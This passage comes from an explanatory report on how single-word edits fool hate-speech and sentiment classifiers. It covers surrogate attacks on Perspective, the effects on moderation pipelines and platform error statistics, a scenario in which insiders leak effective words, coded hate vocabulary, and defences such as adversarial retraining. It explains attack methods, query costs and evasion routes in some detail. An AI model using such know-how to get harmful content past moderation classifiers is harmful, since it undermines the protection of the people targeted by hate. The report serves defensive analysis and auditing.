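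HateBench describes the surrogate attack as 13 to 21 times faster than the direct one, but that figure excludes the work of building the surrogate. The training set had about 5,800 texts, and the service had to classify each one. The direct attack takes 329 queries per text, so the surrogate starts to save queries after about 18 texts. Building a surrogate would be pointless for someone with one post to publish, but more attractive to someone who wanted to publish thousands and didn't mind losing more than half of them.

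These edits were also larger than the direct ones. TextFooler changed 18.9% of the words when it worked through the RoBERTa surrogate for Perspective, compared with 11.9% when it attacked Perspective directly. The experiment is evidence that attacks developed on one classifier can partly carry over to a commercial service, but it doesn't show that replacing a single word would be enough.

### Repeating a test when the service has changed

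A downloaded model gives the same scores every time, which makes results easier to replicate. In their replication of HateBench, Becker and colleagues reran TextFooler on the original texts. Against TweetHate, a downloaded model, they got the same success rate as before (97.5%) and the same average number of queries (207). Against Perspective, the success rate also matched (96.6%), but the average number of queries was 322 instead of 329. TextFooler runs the same way when it gets the same scores, so Perspective's scores had probably shifted a little since the original tests. Becker and colleagues say they could not tell whether the model had been updated.

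Other shifts have been large. In their paper on Perspective's closure, Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. Around 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the text was unchanged. The rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public ranking of toxicity.

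If a researcher scores the original sentences in January and the versions with one word changed in June, a changed label could come from the edit or from an update to the service in between. Scoring both versions on the same day largely avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with comparisons between studies. A lower success rate in a later study could mean that the service has become more robust, or that retraining has moved its scores relative to an unchanged threshold.

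Researchers also cannot rely on announcements to learn when a service has changed. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Perspective's maintainers ran a mailing list for changes but said that they could not report every model update and that scores might change without notice. The paper recommends recording the date of every score and rescoring a fixed set of control texts whenever new results come in, since a change in their scores means that the service has changed.

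With Perspective closing at the end of December 2026, Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 collections. Researchers can use these scores to check old findings about those texts, but not to study new edits, because the edited sentences would have no scores.

OpenAI's endpoint gives customers more control over which model version they use, but only if they request a specific one. The default name, "omni-moderation-latest", points to whichever model OpenAI currently provides. Becker and colleagues instead requested a dated version from September 2024, so other researchers can repeat their tests for as long as OpenAI keeps that version available. The "newer" model in their results was therefore already two years old when they published them, and a site that uses the default name may now be getting verdicts from a different model.

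## What these errors do to moderation and review systems

When a changed word lowers a hateful post's score, the platform may leave the post up, hold it for a moderator, or remove it anyway, depending on how the platform uses its scores and whether anyone later reports the post.

### One post in three systems

Suppose the cascade removes posts that score above 0.9, leaves up those below 0.3, and sends the rest to a moderator. These thresholds are invented for the example. A hateful post has a z of 3, and therefore a score of 0.95, before its author adds a word. The table shows the result if the word lowers z by 1.5, 3.5 or 5.

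| Score after the edit | Automatic removal above 0.7 | Human review, highest scores first | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | comes down | a moderator reads it slightly later | goes to a moderator |
| 0.38 | stays up | waits behind many other posts | goes to a moderator |
| 0.12 | stays up | probably goes unread | stays up unread |

The cascade handles the middle case best, because a person can correct a score of 0.38. But it saves labour by accepting very low and very high scores without review, so it misses errors when a word makes the classifier confidently wrong. Sending moderators the least certain posts first has the same weakness. The ranking value p(1 − p) is 0.24 for a score of 0.38 but only 0.02 for a score of 0.02, so moderators see the most confident mistakes last.

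A cascade also removes some harmless posts without review, but the users who wrote them usually notice and can appeal. A user whose hateful post stays up has no reason to complain, so no one at the platform will look at the post unless a reader reports it.

Real systems combine these arrangements. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), published under the EU's online platform law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), explains that the company's AI typically ignores a post, demotes it so fewer people see it, or removes it. The AI also selects posts for human review based on their severity, their spread, and the likelihood that they break the rules. A word that lowers the estimated likelihood could therefore turn a removal into a demotion and make human review less likely, although a post that spreads widely might still reach a reviewer.

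### A million posts

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are hateful, and its classifier has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless posts. The classifier catches 9,000 hateful posts, misses 1,000, and flags 9,900 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong even when nobody has edited a post.

Now suppose that 5% of the hateful posts, or 500 posts, contain a word that is effective against this classifier. The classifier would otherwise have caught 450 of them, but it now misses 60% of those, or 270 posts.

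| | Hateful posts | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the word | 500 | 180 | 36% |
| Without the word | 9,500 | 8,550 | 90% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,730 | 87.3% |

Overall recall falls by only 2.7 points, which a platform could easily attribute to chance or a change in the news. But people who use the word raise their chance of getting a hateful post past the classifier from 10% to 64%.

The overall figure also depends on how many people use the word. If s is the share of hateful posts that contain it,

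recall = 0.9 × (1 − 0.6s)

If the share rose from 5% to 50%, recall would drop to 63% without any change to the classifier.

The 60% is an assumption. The one-word attack on a research hate-speech classifier succeeded more often, but it could use a different word and position for each text. Someone who adds the same word to every post would probably succeed less often.

The platform could lower its threshold to catch more of these posts. If this raised the false-positive rate to 2%, it would flag 19,800 harmless posts, 9,900 more than before. Even if the platform recovered all 270 hateful posts, it would add about 37 false positives for each one. The lower threshold would probably also catch some of the 1,000 posts that the classifier missed from the start, so the ratio might be somewhat better. But it would still miss posts whose scores the word had pushed close to 0.

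An automatic removal system would delete those 9,900 posts. If moderators reviewed them instead, at 30 seconds each, it would take about 83 hours.

### When a harmless word gets a post removed

Averages can be just as misleading about over-moderation. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the platform's 990,000 harmless posts, or 9,900 posts. If 2% of the harmless posts contain a certain identity term and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those, they account for 1,980 of the wrong flags. The other 970,200 harmless posts account for the remaining 7,920, a rate of about 0.8%. A harmless post with the term is therefore about twelve times as likely to be flagged as one without it.

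Wrongful removal often affects people who mention their own group when writing about their lives, or people replying to abuse. Hartmann and colleagues describe earlier research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led disabled people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. Missed abuse can also drive its targets away. The same group can suffer both harms. The five services in the 2024 audit flagged too much harmless content about LGBTQIA+ people and also missed implicit hate directed at them. Lowering the threshold to catch more hate would also flag more harmless posts, especially those that an identity term had already pushed close to the threshold.

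A wrong verdict can also get a user's account suspended. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a user in Romania whom TikTok suspended for hate speech. The centre, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. The user had complained in March 2025, but the centre did not receive the post from TikTok until May. A human reviewer could have made the original mistake, so the case does not show how often classifiers cause wrong verdicts.

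### Customer reviews

Misclassifying a review does less damage than getting a moderation decision wrong, but the errors can add up. Suppose a travel site uses a sentiment classifier to rank hotels by their percentage of favourable reviews. One hotel has 400 reviews, 348 (87%) of them favourable. If 40 of the favourable reviews mention the name of the hotel's street, and the classifier labels 30% of those negative because of the name, the hotel loses 12 favourable reviews and drops to 84%, below a competitor with 85%.

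Random errors in both directions partly cancel out, but these errors all lower the percentage. Collecting more reviews doesn't help, because with 4,000 reviews and the same share mentioning the street, the hotel would still lose three points. If a chain compares its branches with a classifier that reacts to place names, as commercial products did in the 2020 tests, two branches could get different results for the same comments.

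Summaries by topic are more fragile because they rely on fewer reviews. If only 12 guests mention breakfast, a single flip changes the breakfast score by eight points.

Star ratings limit the harm from these errors. The guest chooses the stars directly, so the wording of the review can't change them, and a site that ranks hotels by stars avoids the problem. A site can also use the stars to check the classifier, for instance by having someone read any five-star review that it labels negative. This check works less well for three-star reviews, and one rating for a whole stay gives little information about breakfast. Survey answers and emails to customer service often have no stars.

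Deliberate one-word edits seem less useful in review systems than in moderation. Someone who wants to promote a hotel dishonestly can post a fake review full of praise, which will count as favourable without a special word. A hotel that wants to hide real complaints can't edit what its guests write. Most single-word errors in reviews are therefore probably accidental.

### Do reports, account signals and appeals catch the failures?

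Platforms have other safeguards besides classifiers. Readers report posts that the classifier missed, other software looks for suspicious behaviour, and people whose posts were wrongly removed can appeal. If these safeguards caught most of the classifier's failures, its weakness would matter much less.

Reports are the best safeguard against missed hate because they don't depend on the score. During the first half of 2025, Meta had people review every notice of illegal content that Facebook received under Article 16 of the DSA, and the median time to act was 9.2 hours. (These notices are separate from ordinary reports that a post breaks Facebook's own rules.) But somebody has to report the post, and then the reviewer has to make the right decision. If users reported 30% of the 1,270 hateful posts missed in the example, and reviewers removed 70% of those, 267 would come down and 1,003 would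 stay up. Even if reviewers were right 90% of the time, users would have to report 56% of the missed posts to get half of them removed. Such a high reporting rate seems unlikely for hate posted in a group whose members agree with it.

Reviewers make mistakes with reported posts. Appeals Centre Europe examined 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up content reported as hate speech. In 1,006 of them (70%), the centre disagreed with the platform and judged that the content broke the platform's rules. People choose which decisions to dispute and presumably pick ones they expect to win, so 70% shouldn't be read as the error rate for all such decisions.

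Meta now leaves more of this work to users. In January 2025 it began to limit proactive enforcement to the most serious violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in early 2025, the fewest since 2018. A language model may also review a user's report instead of a person, in line with the plans in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

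Account signals help mainly against bulk posting. Facebook limits how quickly an account can post, and its matching software finds exact and near-identical copies of content that Meta has already found to break its rules. A long post with one word changed may well still match. These measures are an obstacle to someone who wants to repost the same text thousands of times, but matching can't help until Meta has identified some version of the text as a violation, and a rate limit doesn't affect someone who posts once a day.

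Appeals correct a large number of wrongful removals. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. These appeals concerned all kinds of content and accounts. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform was wrong, and many people with a good case never appeal.

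Appeals help much less when a classifier misses hate speech. EU users who have reported a post can challenge a platform's decision to keep it, and such disputes made up 39% of the eligible cases at Appeals Centre Europe. But the centre's decisions took 65 days on average, and platforms don't have to follow them. In 72% of its decisions, the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content. Most of these default decisions concerned suspended accounts.

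The safeguards are therefore stronger against over-moderation, because the affected user knows what happened and has a reason to act. They correct under-moderation only if a reader makes the effort to report the post and a reviewer agrees with the report.

### What platforms publish about automation and errors

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. A common template, in force since July 2025, includes accuracy, precision and recall, and the largest platforms must give separate figures for each official EU language.

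Facebook automates a smaller share of its hate-speech removals in the EU than of its removals overall. In the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 19.3 million of the 23.8 million posts and other pieces of unpaid content that Facebook removed there, or 81%. Much of this was spam, and without spam the share was 66%. For hateful conduct it was 49% (453,083 of 923,388 removals), and for bullying and harassment it was 15%. However, software also helps choose what human reviewers see.

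Platforms are hard to compare because they report automation inconsistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 against the EU's database of individual moderation decisions. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions in the database as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, even though it made them almost instantly.

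The platforms' reported error figures look much better than the results of independent tests, with a few striking exceptions. They cover all kinds of violation, so error rates for hate speech may differ. The last column shows the share of violating posts that the other three figures imply, which the platforms did not report themselves.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
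|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

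The implied share follows from the definitions if a platform measured all three figures on the same posts. Let A, P and R be accuracy, precision and recall, and let v be the share of posts that violate the rules. Missed violations make up v(1 − R) of all posts, and wrongly flagged posts make up vR(1/P − 1). Together they are all the errors, 1 − A, so

v = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

For YouTube, this gives 0.0108/0.9987, or about 1%. That is plausible for an ordinary stream of posts, and it explains how recall can be so low when accuracy is high.

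For X and TikTok, the implied shares of rule-breaking posts are 75% and 96%. It is implausible that 96% of all TikTok posts break the rules, so the platform probably tested posts that its systems or users had already flagged. Recall measured on such posts leaves out violations that the classifier confidently passed and nobody reported, which are the kind that a successful single-word change would produce. Snapchat's three figures can't describe the same set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 90% and the reported accuracy is lower. Averaging separate results for each country might explain the discrepancy.

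We therefore can't conclude that X catches a share of violations hundreds of times as large as YouTube's. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already criticized many platforms for not clearly explaining how they calculate the statistics in their reports.

The law allows such differences. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by Meta staff, point out that neither Article 15 nor the template specifies what "accuracy" should be computed from. A platform could have reviewers recheck a random sample of its decisions, or report the share of decisions that appeals did not overturn. The second method would let a platform raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals. The rules also don't require platforms to set a target in advance, so a poor result does not count as missing one.

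Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct worldwide at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. These figures cover only over-moderation, not violating posts that were left up.

### Can averages reveal a weakness to deliberate edits?

Even honestly reported, well-defined averages are unlikely to reveal the drop in recall. In the example, an auditor who read 5,000 random posts would find about 50 hateful ones, of which two or three would contain the effective word. With 50 hateful posts, the margin of error for a recall near 90% is about eight points either way. To tell 87.3% from 90%, the auditor would need about 1,000 hateful posts from before the change and another 1,000 from after it, which means reading around 200,000 random posts in total.

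Averages over time can also hide short bursts of errors. Meta said that its rate of mistakes stayed consistent in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". If errors doubled for one week of a 13-week quarter, the quarterly total would rise by less than 8%. A word that fooled the classifier for a week before Meta retrained it could raise the quarterly total just as little.

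The DSA requires the figures to be broken down by language. This would help find a classifier that works badly in Maltese, but it would not separate posts that contain one particular word from the rest.

Agarwal and colleagues propose using records that platforms already have. Every post that a platform leaves up and later removes after a confirmed report is evidence of a miss, so recall cannot be higher than

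T / (T + C)

where T is the number of correct removals and C is the number of confirmed misses. (The formula assumes that T includes every correct removal of this kind of content, whichever system made it, and that the later removals were themselves correct.) The ceiling holds however few people report posts, but with few reports it is too high to be useful. If the platform in the example confirmed 267 misses, the ceiling would be 8,730/8,997, or 97%, nearly ten points above the true recall. A ceiling of 97% would not contradict a platform that claimed 90%.

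More fundamentally, all these figures describe posts that people have already written. Before anyone discovers a word that makes the classifier miss hateful posts, hardly any hateful posts contain it, and the classifier's measured recall of 90% is accurate. The classifier already has this weakness, but a platform can find it only by testing edited posts.

### The Oversight Board's questions about language models

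The next generation of moderation systems may have different weaknesses. In March 2026, Meta said that its new AI systems would take on areas where "adversarial actors are constantly changing their tactics", such as drug sales and scams. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. But results on ordinary solicitation posts don't show how well the systems would catch hateful posts that someone has edited to evade them.

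On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the public for advice on using large language models in moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board expects benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations for users, and less distressing work for human reviewers. It also names risks, including bias, invented facts, and difficulty with sarcasm and coded language. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

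Several of its questions bear on single-word changes, though it does not name them. They include how platforms should choose which posts to send to human reviewers, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models. If a language model decides which posts people review, a word that makes it confidently wrong will have the same effect as in an older cascade. An audit that samples only ordinary posts would be unlikely to find such a word.

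CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, said that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. According to The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate*, its examples include hateful posts labelled as comedy or education, and comments praising Hitler under a news report about a murder. These examples don't show how often language models miss such posts, but the comments illustrate a gap in most of the single-word tests, which give the classifier one text at a time. A reply that looks innocent by itself can be hateful under a particular post, and a model given only the reply can't detect this.

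## How insiders could pass effective words to other users

Someone posting on a social network usually can't test thousands of versions of a sentence to find a word that gets it past the classifier. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider with access to the classifier might calculate each word's flip capability (κ) and leak the most effective words to malicious users. They mention this in a single sentence, to show that a method that needs the classifier's gradients could still matter in practice, and they cite no case in which it has happened.

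For the scenario to work, the insider must be able to find the words, and a short list of them must work on many posts. Recipients must be able to use the list without any access of their own, and the words must keep working after the platform updates its classifier. The list must also tell recipients something they couldn't easily have found out themselves. There is good evidence that an insider could make such a list, but much less evidence that it would be useful to anyone else.

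### Making the list

Anyone who can copy the weights of a BERT-type classifier could probably find its high-impact words with little computing time. In the exhaustive measurement on film reviews, one graphics processor checked roughly 1,500 edited versions a second. At that speed, the 12 million runs that the gradient shortcut needs for 1,000 reviews would take a little over two hours, plus some time for the gradients. Chandler reports that the researchers let anyone download the software for free.

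Some of the words ranked highest by κ may only make harmless posts look hateful, though, and others may work only by replacing the hateful part of a sentence. Somebody would still have to work out which words get a post past the classifier while leaving it hateful.

There is strong evidence that a short list of words can work on many texts against research models. With a list of only 50 words, the one-word attack flipped 92.1% of a BERT hate-speech classifier's correct verdicts. But the attack chose a word and a position separately for each text, and it could check every choice against the classifier. A platform's own classifier might have more or fewer effective words than the research models.

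A short list of effective words is also easier to leak than the classifier itself. An employee can memorise ten words and tell a friend, whereas a classifier with 184 million weights fills several hundred megabytes, and a security team can set up an alert for copies of files that size.

### Using the words without testing them

Even with the complete list, the one-word attack needed an average of 470 queries per film review. People who received a leaked list normally couldn't run those queries, so they would pick a word, put it somewhere in the post and see what happened.

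κ says little about how often that would succeed, since one working position is enough for a text to count. Take a word with a κ of 49.4% and a text of 32 words. If the writer chooses the position at random, the chance of a flip depends on how many positions work in the texts that the word can flip:

| Positions that work | Chance that one blind attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 of 32 | 1.5% |
| 8 of 32 | 12% |
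| 16 of 32 | 25% |
| 32 of 32 | 49% |

Xu and colleagues don't report how many positions usually work, but their query count gives a clue. The attack stopped work on a review once it had found 50 versions that flipped the verdict. It therefore found at most about 50 flips for every 470 queries, so no more than about 11% of the versions it tried were flips, although every one of them used a word from the top 50. (For a typical review the chance could be higher, because the attack finishes quickly with reviews that flip easily, and they contribute few queries to the total.)

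Writers who want to keep their message can't replace just any word, because the replacement that lowers the score most may be the one that removes the slur. Adding a word would leave the slur in place, but κ measures only replacements.

Failed attempts can also lead to suspension. If each attempt has an 11% chance of success and the platform suspends an account after removing three of its posts, about 30% of users would get a post through within three attempts, and the rest would be suspended. Users who compared results would do better over time, but they would then be relying on their own tests as much as on the leak.

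Recipients could test the words properly if the platform used a moderation service that anyone can buy, but then they would hardly need an insider. TextFooler, which starts without a list, needed an average of 329 queries per text to get hateful posts past Perspective in the HateBench study. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different texts and classifiers and TextFooler may change several words. But they suggest that a list saves little work for someone who can already query the classifier.

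### How long a list would keep working

Retraining can change every word's κ, and Xu and colleagues don't report how well an old list works afterwards. Some words would probably still work, because they rely on patterns in the training data that a new model can also learn. The trigger "nobody", for example, transferred between models trained on the same sentences. A platform that retrains its classifier on mostly the same posts could easily preserve its weak spots, but retraining on posts that contain the leaked words would be more likely to remove them.

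How long a list works also depends on how often the classifier changes. A site that requests the September 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation model still gets the same model, so a list made for it two years ago should still work. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the email security company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and one of its detection engines adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. A list made for a system like that could be out of date before anyone used it.

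Wide use would also make a list stop working sooner. As more people add the same word to hateful posts, readers report more of those posts and moderators label them as hateful, which gives the platform labels to train on. A list shared among a dozen people could work for much longer than one that thousands have seen, but it would do less damage.

### What outsiders can learn without a leak

If a forum uses an open model such as Llama Guard 3 without further training, insiders have no secret to leak, because anyone can download the same weights and measure κ. If the forum has fine-tuned the model on its own posts, the public version is only a rough guide. Outsiders can also train an imitation on a service's outputs, although in HateBench fewer than half of the edits developed on an imitation of Perspective worked on Perspective itself.

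Researchers have copied a deployed spam filter in much the same way. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes how outsiders could collect the scores that Proofpoint's product wrote into email headers, build a "copy-cat" classifier from them, and use what they learned from the copy to write emails that get better scores. Outsiders could see the scores because some mail systems returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the headers attached.

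Proofpoint rated the problem low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. It said that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that the vast majority of its customers also used a second engine, which the method could not copy. Neither document describes spammers exploiting the weakness. The case shows that people can learn a lot about a deployed classifier from visible scores without an insider's help, though it doesn't show that changing one word was enough to get an email through.

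Outsiders would learn the most from a leak if the classifier was private, its scores were hidden and its updates were rare. Recipients would also have the least opportunity to test the words under those conditions, so the most dangerous list would contain words that work on the first attempt almost anywhere in a post. κ does not distinguish these words from words that work in only one position.

### What insiders have passed on

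Insiders at large platforms have sold confidential information before. In *United States v. Rosenberg* (2020), the US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Washington brought charges against six people over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors. The defendants were mainly consultants to merchants who sell through Amazon's site. According to the indictment, they had paid more than $100,000 in bribes since 2017 and had received terabytes of internal files in return. The files included:

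- the formulae behind Amazon's search engine, its ranking of product reviews and its choice of default sellers
- the criteria for suspending or reinstating accounts and products
- internal notes on hundreds of merchants' accounts
- names and contact details of thousands of customers and employees

In *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020), prosecutors alleged that at least ten insiders took bribes, and that information about Amazon's algorithms allowed the consultants to flood competitors' pages with fake negative reviews.

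Two of the defendants admitted in their plea agreements to conspiring to pay bribes for confidential business information and to manipulate customer reviews, according to the same office's summary, *Two New Yorkers plead guilty in scheme to bribe Amazon employees*. The court in Seattle had sentenced all five defendants based in the United States by September 2023, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). The detailed list of stolen formulae, however, is an allegation from the indictment.

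The case supports two parts of the leak scenario, because insiders were willing to sell information about how a platform's systems worked and buyers passed it on. Prosecutors reported in *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison* that one defendant, Hadis Nuhanovic, paid an Amazon employee more than $20,000 for inside information and then sold some of it to others. The IRS (2022) described another defendant, former Amazon employee Rohit Kadimisetty, as a middleman who recruited employees in India, gave them tasks on behalf of merchants and arranged the bribes.

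But the stolen information, as the indictment describes it, did not include words that fool a text classifier. The closest item is the formula for ranking reviews, which helps decide which reviews shoppers see first. The indictment lists recency, length and helpful votes as examples of what makes a review prominent. A merchant could exploit all three without changing the output of any sentiment classifier.

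The insiders could also sell more dependable help by reinstating a suspended account or explaining why Amazon had suspended it. Ephraim Rosenberg, the first-named defendant, bought internal notes that clients could use to write their appeals, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023). A moderator who can restore a deleted post has less reason to sell a word that might have kept it up. But a leaked word can help any number of people without leaving a record under the moderator's name, as restoring a post does.

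Twitter's best-known insider case involved information about users. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships for the Middle East, gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents who used the site. The official wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a legal summary on a website for federal defence lawyers. The US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced his sentence in *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*. In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document to obstruct the FBI because he was tried on that charge in the wrong state, according to Raymond's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026). Prosecutors also accused a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses,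 which can reveal a person's location, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023).

This case shows that an employee outside the technical teams can have access worth a large bribe. It is weaker evidence for the leak scenario than the Amazon case because it concerns personal data, not the workings of a moderation system. A buyer can use a dissident's phone number immediately, and it stays correct after Twitter retrains a model, while leaked words might stop working.

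Neither case involved a leaked list of effective words, and Xu and colleagues cite no other case, so this misuse is possible but has not been demonstrated. Because a leak by word of mouth could easily go unnoticed, the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

### Coded words that spread without insiders

Even without help from insiders, users find words that moderation systems miss. *Lexical laundering* (Benzoni, 2026) traced how antisemitic vocabulary travels from 4chan, a largely anonymous forum, to bigger platforms. For this study, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, used about 305,000 antisemitic posts it had collected from more than 15 platforms and forums between September 2025 and March 2026.

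Most words coined on 4chan die out. People who use both 4chan and X bring some of the others to X, where users who don't know their origin pick them up. With enough repetition, these words become ordinary slang. How far a word spreads depends largely on whether it can pass as innocent. One openly abusive suffix has hardly spread, and nearly three quarters of its antisemitic uses are still on 4chan. A word for processed food that alludes to a conspiracy theory about Jewish elites has spread much further. It was almost entirely confined to forums until the end of 2023, but its use surged on several large platforms from late 2025. One health and wellness influencer used it in 37 videos in six months. Some people use the word to refer to the conspiracy theory, while others just mean junk food.

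Other organisations describe similar patterns. *Coded Hate*, from the ADL, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, discusses an innocent-looking phrase about working women that gained an antisemitic meaning in 2025. The Blue Square Alliance, another campaign group, says that people watch a short video and then read the comments to find out how others interpret it. Newcomers can thus learn a code from public comments.

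Replacing a known slur with a coded word is a single-word change that hides the hateful part of a post from everyone who doesn't know the code. The high-impact words in Xu and colleagues' study can leave a slur in plain sight and add misleading evidence elsewhere in the sentence. People repeat a coded word because they find it funny or because it shows that they belong. A word like "Linux" in the middle of an insult does neither, so people would copy it only if they had heard that it fooled the classifier. They could hear this from an insider or from a user who had noticed it by chance.

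Benzoni argues that blocklists can't keep up with new coded words, and that moderation based on embeddings also fails, because a successful coded word is close in meaning to ordinary talk about food or entertainment. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test any platform's moderation system. Its own method gives some grounds for optimism, because a language model sorted the posts into antisemitic and other, and its labels matched hand-coded samples fairly well (F1 of 0.87). But the researchers had first selected the posts using about 1,000 known keywords, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle a word that nobody had listed yet.

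### Controls inside a platform

Amazon already had rules against what its insiders did. According to the indictment, it restricted access to confidential files and let staff use its tools for suspending and reinstating merchants only for work. Many of the insiders needed those tools for their jobs, so a ban on private use did little to stop them. To protect a classifier, a platform has to forbid misuse and also make it hard to carry out and easy to detect.

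The first step is to restrict access to the weights, which few employees need. That isn't enough if many others can score texts in bulk, because an insider can still find effective words without gradients, only more slowly. A daily limit on scoring would prevent a systematic search, but an insider could still test a few suspected words. If each employee may score 10,000 texts a day, trying all 20,000 words in every position of 1,000 film reviews would require about 640 million scores and take 175 years. Testing six suspected words in every position of fifty 32-word posts would require only 9,600 scores, which fits into one day.

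Query logs can help detect the smaller searches. Someone who tests words on a classifier submits the same post repeatedly, changing one word each time, which looks nothing like ordinary moderation work. The platform's own safety testers do this too, so the log should record which approved test, if any, each run belongs to. Query logs won't show searches by an insider who has copied the weights and runs the classifier on another computer, so the platform also needs a record of who has downloaded the weights.

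Hiding scores from people who don't need them removes another way for insiders to pass on effective words. Proofpoint told customers they could remove the scores from email headers without making the filter less effective. A moderator may need to know that a post is in the queue but not that it scored 0.71.

Separation of duties means that no one person can complete a sensitive task alone. The Amazon case shows what can happen without it, since prosecutors alleged that bribed staff approved merchants' appeals they had helped to write. A platform that tests its own classifier properly will produce a sensitive list of high-impact words. The testers could give this list directly to the team that retrains the classifier, without sharing it with moderators or suppliers. Once retraining has reduced the words' effect, a leak of the old list matters much less.

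Firing insiders has had mixed results. Kadimisetty left the Amazon scheme in late 2018, after the company fired several of his contacts. Nuhanovic responded to the firing of a co-conspirator by recruiting and bribing more employees. Another defendant, according to the indictment, lost his job at Amazon in 2018 and then became a paid consultant to merchants. Former employees can still remember which words worked after they lose access, so a platform may need to retrain the classifier when someone with that knowledge leaves on bad terms.

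A platform can also monitor the words themselves. Benzoni recommends treating a sudden rise in long-dormant forum vocabulary as an early warning. This works best for rare words. If a word normally appears in 20 of a million posts, another 500 hateful posts containing it would be a 26-fold increase, which is easy to detect. If it normally appears in 10,000 posts, another 500 would be a 5% increase, which an ordinary event such as a football match could also cause.

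The hateful posts that the classifier missed are a better place to look for effective words that are common. In the earlier example of a million posts, 320 of the 1,270 missed hateful posts contained the effective word. If the 267 misses that the platform confirmed through reports were typical, about 67 of them, or a quarter, would contain the word, compared with only about 1% of all posts.

Such a rise should prompt a test of the classifier, not automatic removal of every post that contains the word. Only 30% to 50% of the posts that matched ISD's carefully chosen keywords were relevant. The platform can't tell from the rise alone whether the word came from an insider, a copied model or a lucky guess, but it can start fixing the classifier before it knows.

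## What reduces the weakness

A platform that finds high-impact words in its classifier can retrain it, clean up posts before the classifier reads them, or switch to a different kind of model. Retraining has the best experimental support against single-word changes. It cut the one-word attack's success rate on one research hate-speech classifier from 86.1% to 32.3%, but helped much less on some others. Writers who change several words can still get past the retrained classifiers.

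### Retraining on altered sentences

Xu and colleagues developed a retraining method called SP-Defense alongside their attack. It further trains a classifier on sentences that have one word replaced but keep their original labels. The method chooses the replacement words in three ways.

Random replacement swaps the word at any position in a sentence for any word in the vocabulary. Nearly every word can change the classifier's label for some sentences, so even random replacements will occasionally change it.

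Gradient-based replacement looks for the swap most likely to cause an error. If word w replaces the word x at position i, the estimated log probability of the correct label is

v(w, i) = log p + gᵢ · (e(w) − e(x))

where p is the probability of the correct label for the unaltered sentence, gᵢ is the gradient at position i, and e gives a word's embedding. The method makes the swap with the lowest v. This is a rougher version of the shortcut for estimating κ, which blanks out every position in turn. It needs one gradient calculation for a 32-word review instead of 32, a large saving when the extra training covers 20,000 batches of 32 sentences.

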